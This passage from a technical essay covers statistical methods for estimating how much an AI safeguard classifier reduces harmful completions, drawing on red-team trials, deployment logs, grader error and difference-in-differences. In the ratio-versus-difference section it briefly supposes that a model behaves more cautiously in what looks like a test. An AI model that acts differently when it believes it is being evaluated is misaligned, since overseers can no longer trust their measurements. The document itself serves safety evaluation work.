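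Analysts can also choose weights directly so that the trial's covariate averages match the target's. Josey and colleagues do this with *entropy balancing*, which keeps the weights as even as possible while matching the averages. The method needs only averages from the target, not individual records, so an outside auditor could apply it using a developer's published usage statistics without seeing its logs.

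### Why one wrong model is tolerable

A *doubly robust* estimator combines the outcome model with the weights. For each arm of the trial, let g(x) be the model's prediction. The estimated rate in the target is

average of g(x) over the target + weighted average of Y − g(x) over the trial's requests.

The second term corrects the outcome model's errors. If the model is right, its errors average zero in every group, so the second term also averages zero, whatever the weights. If the weights are right, the second term estimates the model's average error in the target, so adding it removes that error.

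For example, suppose a poor outcome model ignores flags and predicts 36 for every request with the safeguard off and 18 for every request with it on. Without correction, it estimates an effect of −18. With the safeguard off, its errors are +16 for flagged accounts and −16 for the rest, and their average under the correct weights is (3.5 × 16 − 6.5 × 16)/10 = −4.8. The corrected rate is therefore 36 − 4.8 = 31.2. The same correction lowers the rate with the safeguard on from 18 to 15.6, so the estimated effect is 15.6 − 31.2 = −15.6 despite the poor model.

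If both models are wrong, the error in each arm's rate is

Σ f₁(x) [weight used − correct weight] [true rate − predicted rate],

with the weights scaled to average 1. Because the two mistakes multiply, reducing both pays off quickly. Using the poor outcome model with equal weights gives −18, an error of 2.4. An analyst who got halfway to the truth with each model would get −16.2, an error of only 0.6.

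Dahabreh and colleagues compared the methods in simulations. In a cohort of 2,000 with about 200 trial participants and an average effect of 1 across the whole cohort, the trial's unadjusted result overestimated the effect on non-participants by 0.77. All the adjusted estimates were close to right on average, but their variances ranged from 0.08 for the outcome model to 4.45 for inverse-odds weights. Dividing those weights by their sum reduced the variance to 1.13, and three doubly robust versions had variances of 0.15 to 0.26. Every model in these simulations was correct, which favors the outcome model. They warn that a doubly robust estimate can do worse than the outcome model alone when the outcome model is wrong and the weights vary widely.

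The paper also applies the methods to a real trial of coronary artery surgery, for which 780 eligible patients agreed to randomisation and 1,319 declined. Surgery lowered participants' ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points (95% interval from an 8.7-point reduction to a 2.7-point increase). The doubly robust estimate for those who declined was a reduction of 1.4 points, with a similarly wide interval. The adjustment made little difference because the two groups were already alike in their recorded features, which is probably much less true of red-teamers and ordinary users.

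Double robustness protects only against a badly specified model. If API requests respond differently to the safeguard for some unrecorded reason, standardisation, weighting and the doubly robust estimator will all still return −15.6, so their agreement is not evidence that the conditions hold.

### Excluded groups and infinite weights

The inverse-odds weight divides by the probability of taking part in the trial, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Suppose only 5% of the 2,000 trial requests came from accounts without flags. Each arm would then have only 50 such requests to represent 65% of the target. At the rates in the table, we would expect 1 harmful completion among those 50 with the safeguard off and 0.5 with it on, so most of the estimate would depend on one or two events.

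If the trial excluded unflagged accounts altogether, their weight would be infinite and there would be no requests to apply it to. An analyst who weighted the remaining requests anyway would get −26, the effect for flagged accounts alone. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend checking that the weights add up to roughly the number of records in the target sample. This would catch the mistake, because the weights would add up to 3,500 instead of 10,000.

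But this check covers only the covariates in the model. In the running example, the weights add up to exactly 10,000 even though the trial contains no API requests. Adding the product as a covariate would make the weight for every API request infinite.

An outcome model will still produce an estimate for a group excluded from the trial by extending the pattern it found in other groups. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) cautions that such extrapolation is hard to diagnose and that even a small error in the model within the observed range can lead to poor predictions outside it. The doubly robust estimator has the same problem, because the trial has no outcomes from the excluded group to correct the model with.

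More data helps if a group is missing from the trial by chance, but not if the trial's rules exclude it. For excluded groups, *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) gives two options: make further assumptions or narrow the target population. Narrowing it to chat would give a more defensible estimate of −18, but that estimate would cover only 40% of risky requests. Capping the largest weights, a common fix for unstable estimates, also changes the population the estimate describes.

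### Ratios or differences

So far the calculation has carried over differences in rates. Many medical researchers believe that ratios are more stable across populations, and the choice can greatly change the estimated effect. The trial's overall rate was 36 without the safeguard and 18 with it, a difference of −18 and a ratio of 0.5. For a group whose rate without the safeguard is 60, carrying over the ratio gives an effect of −30, while carrying over the difference gives −18. For a group whose rate without it is 10, the ratio gives an effect of −5, while the difference gives an impossible rate of −8 with the safeguard.

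The scale also determines which covariates matter. In the table, flags change the difference from −10 to −26, but the ratio is 0.5 either way. An analyst who carries over the ratio could ignore flags, but would need to know the target population's rate without the safeguard.

Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022), in *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population*, show that assuming the difference in rates carries over from the trial to the target is largely incompatible with assuming the ratio does. Within a covariate group, let the rate without the safeguard be p in the trial and q in the target, and suppose the safeguard multiplies that rate by r in both. The difference is then p(r − 1) in the trial and q(r − 1) in the target. These are equal only if r = 1, meaning the safeguard has no effect, or if p = q, meaning the trial and the target have the same rate without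 the safeguard.

Developers can test whether the rates were the same by checking logs from before the rollout, when nobody had the safeguard. If flags explained the level of harm as well as the effect, the API's rate before the rollout would have been 0.25 × 52 + 0.75 × 20 = 28. In the running example, it was 50 for accounts about to receive the safeguard and 30 for the others, so the overall rate was at least 30. At least one group of API accounts therefore has a different starting rate from its counterpart in the trial, and the analyst has to choose between the scales. Carrying over the difference gives an effect of −14 for the API, while carrying over the ratio halves a rate between 30 and 50, which gives an effect between −15 and −25. The estimate of −15.6 for all users depends on choosing the difference.

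There is some reason to prefer the ratio to the difference for AI safeguards. A classifier that catches a fixed share of harmful answers, regardless of who asks, would produce a constant ratio. The similar percentage reductions in the replayed and automated attacks on Anthropic's classifiers fit that pattern. Wang, Levis and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures*, also point out that taking part in a trial may affect outcomes directly, for example through better medical advice, without changing the ratio. Likewise, if a model behaves more cautiously in what looks like a test, this can shrink the difference without changing the ratio.

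The argument against using the ratio is that people who are good at getting round the model's own training, and so have a high success rate without the safeguard, are probably good at getting round the classifier too. The safeguard would then remove a smaller share of harm in the groups where harm is greatest. *A causal meta-analysis framework for clinical trials with unequal randomization ratios* identifies the same problem in medicine, where the assumption of a constant ratio can fail because relative effects are correlated with baseline risk. Dahabreh and colleagues see no logical reason to favour ratios in general and recommend considering each case separately. The evidence on safeguards is too thin to settle the choice, so a developer should report both figures.

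The starting rate matters even more once a safeguard covers everyone. Burman, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport*, study a target population in which everybody has the treatment. The outcome with treatment can then be observed directly, and only the outcome without it has to be estimated from the trial. This removes one assumption but requires the trial to give the right *level* of harm without the safeguard, and red-teamers paid to attack a model are unlikely to produce harm at the same rate as ordinary users.

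### Sampling only accounts that had the safeguard

To standardise a trial's result, the analyst needs the covariates of the target population. *Selection on treatment in the target population of generalizability and transportability analyses* (Chiu and Dahabreh, 2022) shows that taking these covariates only from people who already receive the treatment can produce an estimate that does not describe any group of people. For an AI safeguard, this restriction may be convenient because the classifier's scores exist only for accounts where it ran.

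Chiu and Dahabreh give an example that compares dabigatran, a newer blood thinner, with warfarin, an older one. Researchers often carry such a trial's result over to patients in insurance records who took one of the drugs. In a simulated population of 100,000, Chiu and Dahabreh adjusted the trial to the covariates of non-participants who took warfarin. They estimated that dabigatran lowered the risk of a bad outcome by 0.1 percentage points, which an analyst would have reported as no effect. In fact, dabigatran raised the risk by 6.4 points in the whole target population and lowered it by 14.9 points among the warfarin users.

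Adjusting the trial result to match the warfarin users causes two errors. In the trial, the newer drug raised risk among people with the recorded covariate and lowered it among people without it. About 73% of the target population had the covariate but only 59% of the warfarin users did, so the adjusted result gives them too little weight to be correct for the whole target population. The result is also wrong for the warfarin users themselves, because doctors chose their drug partly for unrecorded reasons. The trial assigned drugs at random, so a warfarin user outside it differs from a participant with the same recorded covariates.

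The same could easily happen with a safeguard. The running example assumes that, within each product, the effect is the same for accounts with and without the safeguard, which would require flagged accounts to be equally common in both groups. Suppose instead that the developer protected its most worrying accounts first, so that flagged accounts sent 60% of the risky requests from protected API accounts but still 25% of those from all API accounts. An analyst who used the protected accounts as the target sample would estimate the effect for the API as 0.6 × (−26) + 0.4 × (−10) = −19.6 instead of −14, and the effect for all users as about −19 instead of −15.6. If staff had also used private reports to choose which accounts to protect, −19.6 might be wrong even for those accounts.

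The remedy is to sample from all accounts, with or without the safeguard, and to use their covariate values from before the rollout. The timing matters because a classifier can itself raise flags. Accounts with the classifier would then collect more flags, and the analyst would be adjusting for an effect of the safeguard.

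## What deployment logs show, and before-and-after comparison

The transported estimate of −15.6 used the logs only to count flagged accounts. The logs also contain outcomes, including the only ones available from the API. But the raw comparison of accounts with and without the safeguard gave +4.8, as if the safeguard caused harm. An analyst therefore has to work out what distorts the comparison and how much of that can be corrected.

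### Users, time and missing records

In the running example, the riskier accounts got the safeguard first. ChatGPT is a real case of the same confounding. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that routes each message separately and may switch to a more careful model when the conversation turns sensitive or emotional (quoted in Willison, 2025). The careful model therefore gets the more distressed users.

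Confounding of this kind can be large. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for the prompt's content and riskiness reduced the difference to 3 points. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses.

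Comparing the same accounts before and after a rollout removes stable differences between accounts, but it doesn't separate the safeguard's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. The developer may have updated the model, a news story may have prompted curious people to ask about nerve agents, or a new bypass may have spread on a forum. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions during the period, but a before-and-after comparison of a safeguard would include the effects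 of such changes too.

Logs are also incomplete, sometimes because of the safeguard itself. If attackers leave after a refusal while students rephrase and continue, the remaining traffic will look safer than the original traffic, even if the attackers have only moved to another company's model.

Retention rules can similarly distort the harm rate in the logs. Suppose 30 of 1,000 risky requests end in a harmful completion, and the developer keeps only the 50 exchanges that a classifier flagged, 24 of them harmful. The harm rate in the logs is 48%. If a looser classifier flags 200 exchanges, 28 of them harmful, the logged rate falls to 14% although nothing has changed for users.

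Even a large set of logs may omit whole products. Williams and colleagues excluded API and enterprise traffic, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. With those exclusions, the developer in the running example would have no data on the 60% of risky requests that go through the API.

### Scoring harm with an imperfect grader

Developers have too many conversations to read, so they usually have another classifier, a *grader*, decide which answers count as harmful. The safeguard itself should never be the grader. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a Microsoft content filter on 1,250 conversations that people had labelled by hand. Without the filter, 46 responses were harmful. The filter blocked 120 responses, including 16 of the harmful ones, and missed the other 30, so the true reduction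 in harm was 35%. Using the filter as the grader would have given a count of 120 harmful responses without filtering and none with it, a reduction of 100%.

A separate grader makes mistakes too, and the consequences depend on whether it makes the same mistakes with the safeguard on and off. Let r be the true rate of harmful completions, d the share of them that the grader detects, and e the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

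measured rate = d × r + e × (1 − r).

If d and e are the same in both conditions, the measured effect is (d − e) times the true effect. With d = 80% and e = 0.5%, a true fall from 36 to 18 per 1,000 appears as a fall of 14.3 instead of 18.

But an answer disguised well enough to get past the safeguard may well get past the grader too. If the grader detects only 40% of the harmful answers given with the safeguard on, the measured fall becomes 21.5. So the same grader can make the safeguard look worse or better than it is, and the analyst can only find out which by having people check samples from both conditions.

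Blocked requests have no answer to grade. With the safeguard on, each one can be correctly counted as harmless, since nothing harmful went out (if the request went to a weaker model instead, the analyst has to grade that model's answer). But it is a mistake to treat the number of blocks as the number of harmful completions prevented. When Hu and colleagues filtered users' inputs instead of the model's responses, harmful responses fell by 30, from 46 to 16, while harmless and relevant responses fell by about 577. Many of those 577 were probably refusals, because the models already declined most harmful requests. Counting blocks would have overstated the harm prevented about twentyfold. The benchmark's prompts were handwritten and an unusually high share of them were harmful, so the ratio in real traffic could be quite different.

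Leaving blocked requests out of the calculation can also distort the measured effect. Hu and colleagues divide harmful responses by all incoming requests, because a developer can improve the rate per *shown* response just by blocking more. Blocking harmless requests can also raise the rate per shown response. Suppose a safeguard cuts harmful completions from 36 to 18 per 1,000 risky requests by blocking the other 18, but also blocks 400 harmless requests. The rate among the 582 answers that users see is 31 per 1,000, so the safeguard appears to have reduced harm by only 14% when it actually halved it.

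### What developers have published

The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's classifiers in production is a refusal rate. OpenAI published estimates closer to harm prevented in October 2025, after it had updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. The table compares the production estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) with its automated test results on difficult conversations. The last column is calculated from the test scores.

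| Topic | Fall in substandard responses, production | Acceptable responses in tests, old → new GPT-5 | Fall in substandard responses, tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 94% |

The baseline was the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October. During those seven weeks, OpenAI also began testing the routing system that Turley described. The announcement lists wider access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks among other recent changes. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credits the 65% to the new model and additional safeguards together.

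OpenAI did not report results for a group of users who kept the old version over the same weeks. The production figures therefore support the claim that ChatGPT as a whole handled these conversations better after the changes, but they don't isolate the update's effect from the effects of other safeguards or of changes in who was asking. The automated tests also showed an improvement, so a change in users is unlikely to explain all of it. The tests are a poor guide to its size, though, because they showed improvements of 61% and 89% for two topics that both improved by 65% in production.

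The outcome also does not measure harm directly, since a response counted as substandard if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI gave neither the underlying counts nor a margin of error for the production estimates, so outsiders cannot convert the percentages into a number of substandard responses prevented.

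OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses on the then-default model improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These newer figures don't settle the question, because they come from internal tests of hard cases.

Williams and colleagues used a better design with production data. They took real conversations up to a user's latest message, had a new model write the next response, and later compared the results with what happened after release. Replaying the same conversations with a safeguard on and off would remove differences between users and between periods.

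Its accuracy is limited so far. With recent ChatGPT data, the predicted rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.75 on average, which is not much smaller than the factor of 2 by which rates would change if a safeguard halved harm. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of a behaviour per 100,000 responses, when the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, and some of these errors would cancel if the analyst used the same software to replay conversations with and without the safeguard. But the method, like replaying red-team attacks, doesn't measure how people react to the safeguard.

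### Random variation in the logs

A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment on the effect of refusals.

For each conversation, T is 1 if the model's first reply was a refusal, and Y is 1 if the user then sent another message. The covariates, X, were a numerical summary of the prompt's meaning and a risk score from a moderation model. Kireyev kept only prompts with some sign of risk and compared refusals with answers at nearly the same X, using both matched pairs and a doubly robust estimator. If nothing outside X influences both the refusal and whether the user continues, the remaining differences in T are due to chance, and the comparison estimates the effect of refusal in the conversations that the model refused.

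The study covered 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset, 13 of which gave precise enough estimates. In seven of these 13, a refusal made the user less likely to continue, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. One of the six had a positive estimate of 8.2 points (95% interval −5.9 to 22.2), and 78% of its non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. The estimate fell to 1.9 points when Kireyev compared only different users with each other, so persistent users had apparently produced most of the original estimate.

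The design needs decisions that are hard to predict. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and its decisions were so consistent that Kireyev could not get a precise estimate. A classifier that screens inputs against a fixed threshold is even less suitable, because it always makes the same decision about the same prompt. A classifier that screens outputs can make different decisions about the same prompt because the answers vary, but it blocks the more harmful answers, so blocked and unblocked answers differ in the outcome that the developer wants to compare. The method can therefore show what users do after a block, but it is much less useful for measuring the harm that the block prevented.

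Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose that developers log, with each response, an alternative that the system could have shown but didn't, and the relative probability of the two. Given that pair, only chance decided which one the user saw, so hidden differences between users can't confound the comparison. A developer could apply the idea to a safeguard by randomising decisions close to its threshold and logging the probabilities. This would let through some exchanges that the safeguard would otherwise block, which may be acceptable if they are spam but hardly if they involve pathogens.

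### Subtracting the earlier gap

Most rollouts have no useful randomness, so analysts often use *difference-in-differences* (DiD). They take the change over time among accounts that received the safeguard and subtract the change among accounts that did not.

Let Y₁ be the outcome before the rollout and Y₂ the outcome after it. The effect on protected accounts is

E[Y₂(1) | A = 1] − E[Y₂(0) | A = 1].

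The logs contain the first term. The second is the rate that protected accounts would have had without the safeguard, which nobody observed. Parallel trends, in the form given by Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, is the assumption that

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | A = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | A = 0].

Rearranging gives the missing term as the protected accounts' earlier rate plus the other accounts' change:

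E[Y₂(0) | A = 1] = E[Y₁(0) | A = 1] + E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | A = 0].

Nobody had the safeguard before the rollout and the other accounts never got it, so the logs show everything on the right-hand side. (This also requires that users did not change their behaviour in anticipation of the rollout.) Substituting it into the effect gives

effect on protected accounts = E[Y₂ − Y₁ | A = 1] − E[Y₂ − Y₁ | A = 0].

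In chat, the other accounts rose from 20 to 24. Without the safeguard, protected accounts would have risen from 40 to 44, but they fell to 30, so the effect is −14. In the API, protected accounts would have risen from 50 to 60 and instead fell to 44, so the effect is −16. Weighting by each product's share of risky requests gives

0.4 × (−14) + 0.6 × (−16) = −15.2.

DiD changes an apparent harm of 4.8 into a benefit of 15.2, close to the transported estimate of −15.6. The two estimates are close only by coincidence, because their disagreements on chat and the API nearly cancel. DiD gives −14 for chat, where the trial gave −18, and −16 for the API, where the transported estimate was −14. If the testers resembled real chat users, the 4-point difference in chat measures an error in the logs and can be used to calibrate them.

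### When past harm triggers the safeguard

In a hypothetical example, every account averages 30 harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests in the long run, but in any given month half of the accounts happen to be at 40 and half at 20. The developer applies an ineffective safeguard to the accounts at 40. The next month, both groups average 30. Difference-in-differences gives (30 − 40) − (30 − 20) = −20, so the safeguard appears to prevent 20 harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests.

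This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency for an unusually high value to be followed by a more ordinary one. It can bias the before-and-after comparison whenever a developer chooses accounts for their recent misuse, as a sensible developer would. Renson, Dukes and Shahn (2025), in *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies*, conclude that analysts can reject parallel trends if earlier outcomes affect who receives the treatment, unless different influences happen to cancel exactly.

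The bias in DiD depends on how long differences between accounts last. Ghanem and colleagues show that if selection depends on what happened before the rollout, parallel trends holds only if the best forecast of an account's future distance from the average is its present distance. If only a fraction ρ of the pre-rollout gap between the groups would have persisted without the safeguard, the bias is (ρ − 1) times that gap. The gap was 20 in both products, so the corrected effects are 6 − 20ρ in chat and 4 − 20ρ in the API.

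| Share of the earlier gap that would have persisted | Effect in chat | Effect in the API | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (parallel trends) | −14 | −16 | −15.2 |
| 80% | −10 | −12 | −11.2 |
| 50% | −4 | −6 | −5.2 |
| 30% | 0 | −2 | −1.2 |

The bias is proportional to the starting gap, so comparing accounts that started at similar levels makes the result less fragile. In the running example, however, correcting for regression to the mean would widen the disagreement with the trial, because regression to the mean makes DiD overstate the benefit, and DiD's benefit in chat is already smaller than the trial's. For −18 to be right, the gap in chat would have had to widen from 20 to 24, perhaps because a new bypass spread mainly among risky accounts.

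In *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?*, Shahn (2022) simulated 10 million subjects under several models of how outcomes change. When past outcomes influenced treatment, parallel trends held only if both the outcome followed a random walk and the comparison group was everyone not yet treated at that time, including people who would receive treatment later. In a random walk, each month's change is independent of the current level.

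An account that never receives the safeguard must avoid triggering it every month, so using such accounts as the comparison group selects those whose harm was falling or stayed low. In Shahn's random-walk simulation, outcomes in the never-treated group drifted downwards for this reason, which would make a safeguard look less effective than it is. Regression to the mean usually makes a safeguard look more effective, so an analyst can't assume that the comparison understates the effect.

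Adjusting for earlier outcomes may reduce the bias from regression to the mean, but it can also create bias where there was none. Shahn notes that Daw and Hatfield found this in simulations of a random walk. As a rule of thumb, Shahn suggests using DiD for a policy's unintended effects, because they are less likely to have influenced who received the policy. That would mean trusting DiD more to estimate how much legitimate use a safeguard drives away than how much harm it prevents.

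This bias can be serious. Ghanem and colleagues compared DiD estimates with experimental results from NSW, an American job-training programme, where the two groups had very different outcomes before training. DiD without covariates had a large and statistically significant bias. Adjusting for covariates reduced both the pre-training difference and the bias, which is encouraging for developers with good records of why they protected each account.

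### Why similar earlier trends are weak evidence

Analysts usually defend parallel trends by showing that the two groups moved together before the treatment. The data in the useless safeguard example would pass that test, because both groups average 30 in every month except the one that triggered the rollout. A chart that ended just before that month would show two flat, identical lines.

Earlier trends can also fail to predict later ones. Suppose the rates among protected and unprotected accounts both rose by 2 per month for half a year, and then, a week after the rollout, someone posted a new bypass on a forum read mostly by risky users. If the bypass added 10 to the rate among protected accounts only, DiD would understate the safeguard's benefit by 10. Conversely, a temporary outage might have disturbed one group's figures months before the rollout without affecting the comparison around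 it. Parallel earlier trends are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, as Renson, Dukes and Shahn put it. Earlier trends are still worth checking, because a clear divergence needs an explanation. Sensitivity analysis can then show how large a later divergence would have to be to change the conclusion.

The parallel trends assumption also depends on whether changes are measured as differences or ratios. Harm from unprotected chat accounts rose by 4, or a fifth. If harm from protected accounts would also have risen by a fifth, it would have reached 48 instead of 44, and the effect would be −18. In the API, harm from the other accounts rose by a third, so harm from protected accounts would have reached 66.7, and the effect would be −22.7. The chat effect now equals the trial's, but this doesn't validate the ratio scale, because the safeguard removed 37.5% of the harm in chat (from 48 to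 30) and half in the trial.

### From protected accounts to everyone

The derivation recovered what protected accounts would have done without the safeguard, but not what unprotected accounts would have done with it. DiD therefore estimates the effect on accounts that received the safeguard. That estimate helps the developer decide whether to keep the safeguard for those accounts, but not necessarily whether to extend it to everyone else.

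Some of the difference comes from weighting. If chat supplied 77% of protected requests, as in the earlier rollout example, the average effect on protected requests was −14.5. Reweighting the two products to their shares of all risky requests gives −15.2. This relies on the running example's simplification that the effect within each product is the same for protected and unprotected accounts.

Renson, Matthay and Rudolph (2024), in *Transporting treatment effects from difference-in-differences studies*, explain why adjusting for recorded covariates usually isn't enough to apply a DiD result to another population. Suppose chat and the API have identical users, and staff choose which accounts to protect partly from private reports that never reach the logs. If staff protect the worst half of chat accounts but only the worst tenth of API accounts, the selection rule alone will make protected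 API accounts more troublesome than protected chat accounts with the same recorded flags.

The result does extend if the unmeasured confounders don't change the size of the effect. Let U stand for whatever the private reports contain. The condition is that

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, U = u]

is the same for every u. U may still affect how much harm an account causes, which is why the analyst needed DiD in the first place. Protected and unprotected accounts with the same recorded covariates then have the same average effect, and the analyst can standardise it to the whole target population.

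This condition is hard for an AI safeguard to meet. A confounder U, such as an attacker's determination, raises the rate of harm without the safeguard. If the safeguard reduced harm by the same percentage at every level of U, its absolute effect would therefore change with U. The same problem arises when carrying over results from a trial.

In the running example, parallel trends implied that the safeguard cut harm among protected accounts from 44 to 30 in chat, or 32%, and from 60 to 44 in the API, or 27%. Among unprotected accounts, the same percentages would lower the chat rate of 24 by only 7.6 and the API rate of 40 by only 10.7. With half of chat and a tenth of the API protected, the average effect on all users would be about −11 instead of −15.2. Using ratios for the trends as well would give −14.1. The logs can't show which is right, because no unprotected account ever had the safeguard.

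## Correcting the logs by the error found where the trial overlaps them

DiD gave −14 for chat, and the trial gave −18. An analyst who trusts the trial and assumes that DiD is wrong by the same amount in the API can use the difference to correct the API estimate.

### Subtracting the bias found in chat

The *bias* of a log-based estimate is the estimate minus the true effect. In chat it is

−14 − (−18) = +4,

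so DiD understates the benefit by 4 harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests. Chat is the *overlap* in this example, the part of deployment that both the trial and the logs cover. The *constant-bias assumption* is that the bias measured inside the overlap also holds outside it. Under that assumption,

effect in the API = −16 − 4 = −20,

effect on all users = 0.4 × (−18) + 0.6 × (−20) = −19.2.

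Some algebra shows where this number comes from. Let T be the trial's effect, and D_chat and D_API the two DiD estimates. Then

0.4 × T + 0.6 × [D_API − (D_chat − T)] = T + 0.6 × (D_API − D_chat).

The logs contribute only the difference between the two products, so any error that is the same in both cancels. The analyst could have skipped DiD here, because protected accounts started 20 above the others in both products. The raw comparison after the rollout gave +6 in chat and +4 in the API, which also differ by −2, so correcting it gives −19.2 as well. If the starting gaps had differed, DiD would have removed each product's gap, but the raw comparison would not have.

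After DiD, the assumption concerns only how the gap between protected and other accounts would have changed without the safeguard. If the trial is right, the gap would have widened by 4 in chat, and the analyst assumes it would have widened by the same amount in the API.

The assumption depends on the scale. When the earlier calculation used ratios for the trends, DiD gave −18 in chat and −22.7 in the API. The bias in chat is then zero, so the API estimate needs no correction and the effect on all users is −20.8.

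Calling the +4 "bias" is also slightly misleading, because it includes every reason the trial and the logs might disagree. Suppose that paid testers' persistence exaggerated the trial's effect by 4. The true effect in chat would then be −14, as DiD estimated, and the correction would add an error of 4 to a correct API estimate. The same problem could arise if the trial and the logs used different graders.

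The corrected API estimate of −20 also conflicts with the transported estimate of −14, which is based on the assumption that earlier flags explain all the variation in the safeguard's effect. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because both estimates use the same trial and most of its sampling error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. At least one of the two estimates is probably based on a false assumption.

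### Why larger logs don't make the estimate precise

T has a weight of one in the formula, although chat makes up only 40% of risky requests. The trial supplies the chat estimate directly, with weight 0.4, and also the correction to the API, with weight 0.6. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, then

variance = var(T) + 0.6² × [var(D_API) + var(D_chat)].

Suppose the standard error is 3 for the trial and 0.5 for each DiD estimate, which is plausible when the trial is small and the logs are large. The variance is 9 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 9.18, so the standard error is 3.03 and the 95% interval runs from about −25.1 to −13.3. With infinitely large logs, the interval would be the same to one decimal place. A trial four times as large would narrow it to between −22.3 and −16.1.

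DiD without the correction gives −15.2, with an interval from −15.9 to −14.5 that is narrow because it doesn't account for bias. But the estimated bias of +4 has a standard error of about 3, so its interval runs from −2 to +10 and the data are compatible with no bias. Correcting for it lowers the expected squared error only if the true bias, assumed equal in both products, is larger than about 3 in either direction. A developer with a very small trial may do better to report the DiD estimate and say how large a bias would change the decision.

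Yang, Zeng and Wang (2020), in *Improved Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Leveraging Trial and Observational Studies*, work out when observational data do add precision. They define a *confounding function*, the gap in outcomes that would exist between treated and untreated people with the same covariates if nobody had the treatment:

λ(x) = E[Y(0) | A = 1, X = x, S = 0] − E[Y(0) | A = 0, X = x, S = 0],

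where S = 0 marks the observational data. The raw difference in those data is then τ(x) + λ(x), where τ(x) is the effect for people with covariates x. The observational data show only the sum, and the trial is needed to split it.

If the model for the bias λ is flexible enough to reproduce every term in the model for the effect τ, estimating the bias uses all the information in the observational data, and the estimated effect is no more precise than it would be from the trial alone. The observational data improve precision only when the bias is simpler than the effect. In a simulation with 300 people in the trial and 5,000 outside it, the effect depended on the squares of two covariates while the confounding was linear. Adding the observational data cut the variance of the estimated effect by 78% for people at one extreme of a covariate, but by only about 5% for the average effect.

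The running example has the same structure. A developer can use large logs to estimate quite precisely how the effect in the API differs from the effect in chat, as long as the bias is the same in both, but can't use them to estimate the overall level of the effect.

### Letting the bias depend on covariates

The idea of correcting observational data in this way comes from *cross-design synthesis*, a term that goes back at least to a 1992 report for the US General Accounting Office. Degtiar, Layton and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Cross-Design Synthesis Estimators for Generalizability in Medicaid*, describe a version published by Kaizar in 2011. A fixed rule determines who was eligible for the trial, and the bias in the observational estimate is assumed to be the same for eligible and ineligible people:

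bias(eligible) = bias(ineligible).

The calculation that gave −19.2 is of this kind, with chat requests as the eligible group. (Strobl and Lasko's method also uses the trial to correct DiD, but by reweighting its components instead of subtracting a bias.)

A single number for the bias is often too crude. DiD may well be more biased for flagged accounts, whose behaviour is less stable. The table splits the chat estimates by flag, using invented DiD figures that average to the −14 used so far.

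| | Accounts with earlier flags | Accounts without |
|---|---|---|
| DiD in chat | −20 | −8 |
| Trial | −26 | −10 |
| Bias in chat | +6 | +2 |
| Share of risky requests in chat | 50% | 50% |
| Share of risky requests in the API | 25% | 75% |

The bias still averages +4 in chat. But flagged accounts are rarer in the API, so the average bias there should be 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = +3. The API effect becomes −19, and the effect on all users becomes −18.6. The analyst now assumes that the bias is the same in both products for accounts with the same flags, which is more plausible than the original assumption.

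With many covariates, the analyst needs a model for the bias. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, assume that it is linear. Let ω(x) be the difference between treated and untreated people with covariates x in the observational data. They define the correction as η(x) = τ(x) − ω(x), which is the bias with its sign reversed, and assume that

η(x) = θ′x

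for some fixed list of coefficients θ, one for each covariate. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate ω(x) from the observational data, with any suitable regression or machine-learning method.
2. Turn each outcome in the trial into a noisy estimate of the effect. In a trial with equal groups, this means multiplying the outcome by 2 for people with the treatment and by −2 for people without it.
3. Regress the gap between those values and ω(x) on the covariates to get θ, then add θ′x to ω(x) everywhere.

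The second step can be checked on chat requests. With the safeguard on, 18 requests per 1,000 end in a harmful completion, and each counts as +2. With it off, 36 per 1,000 do, and each counts as −2. Half the trial is in each group, so the average is 0.5 × (2 × 18) − 0.5 × (2 × 36) = −18 per 1,000, which is the trial's effect.

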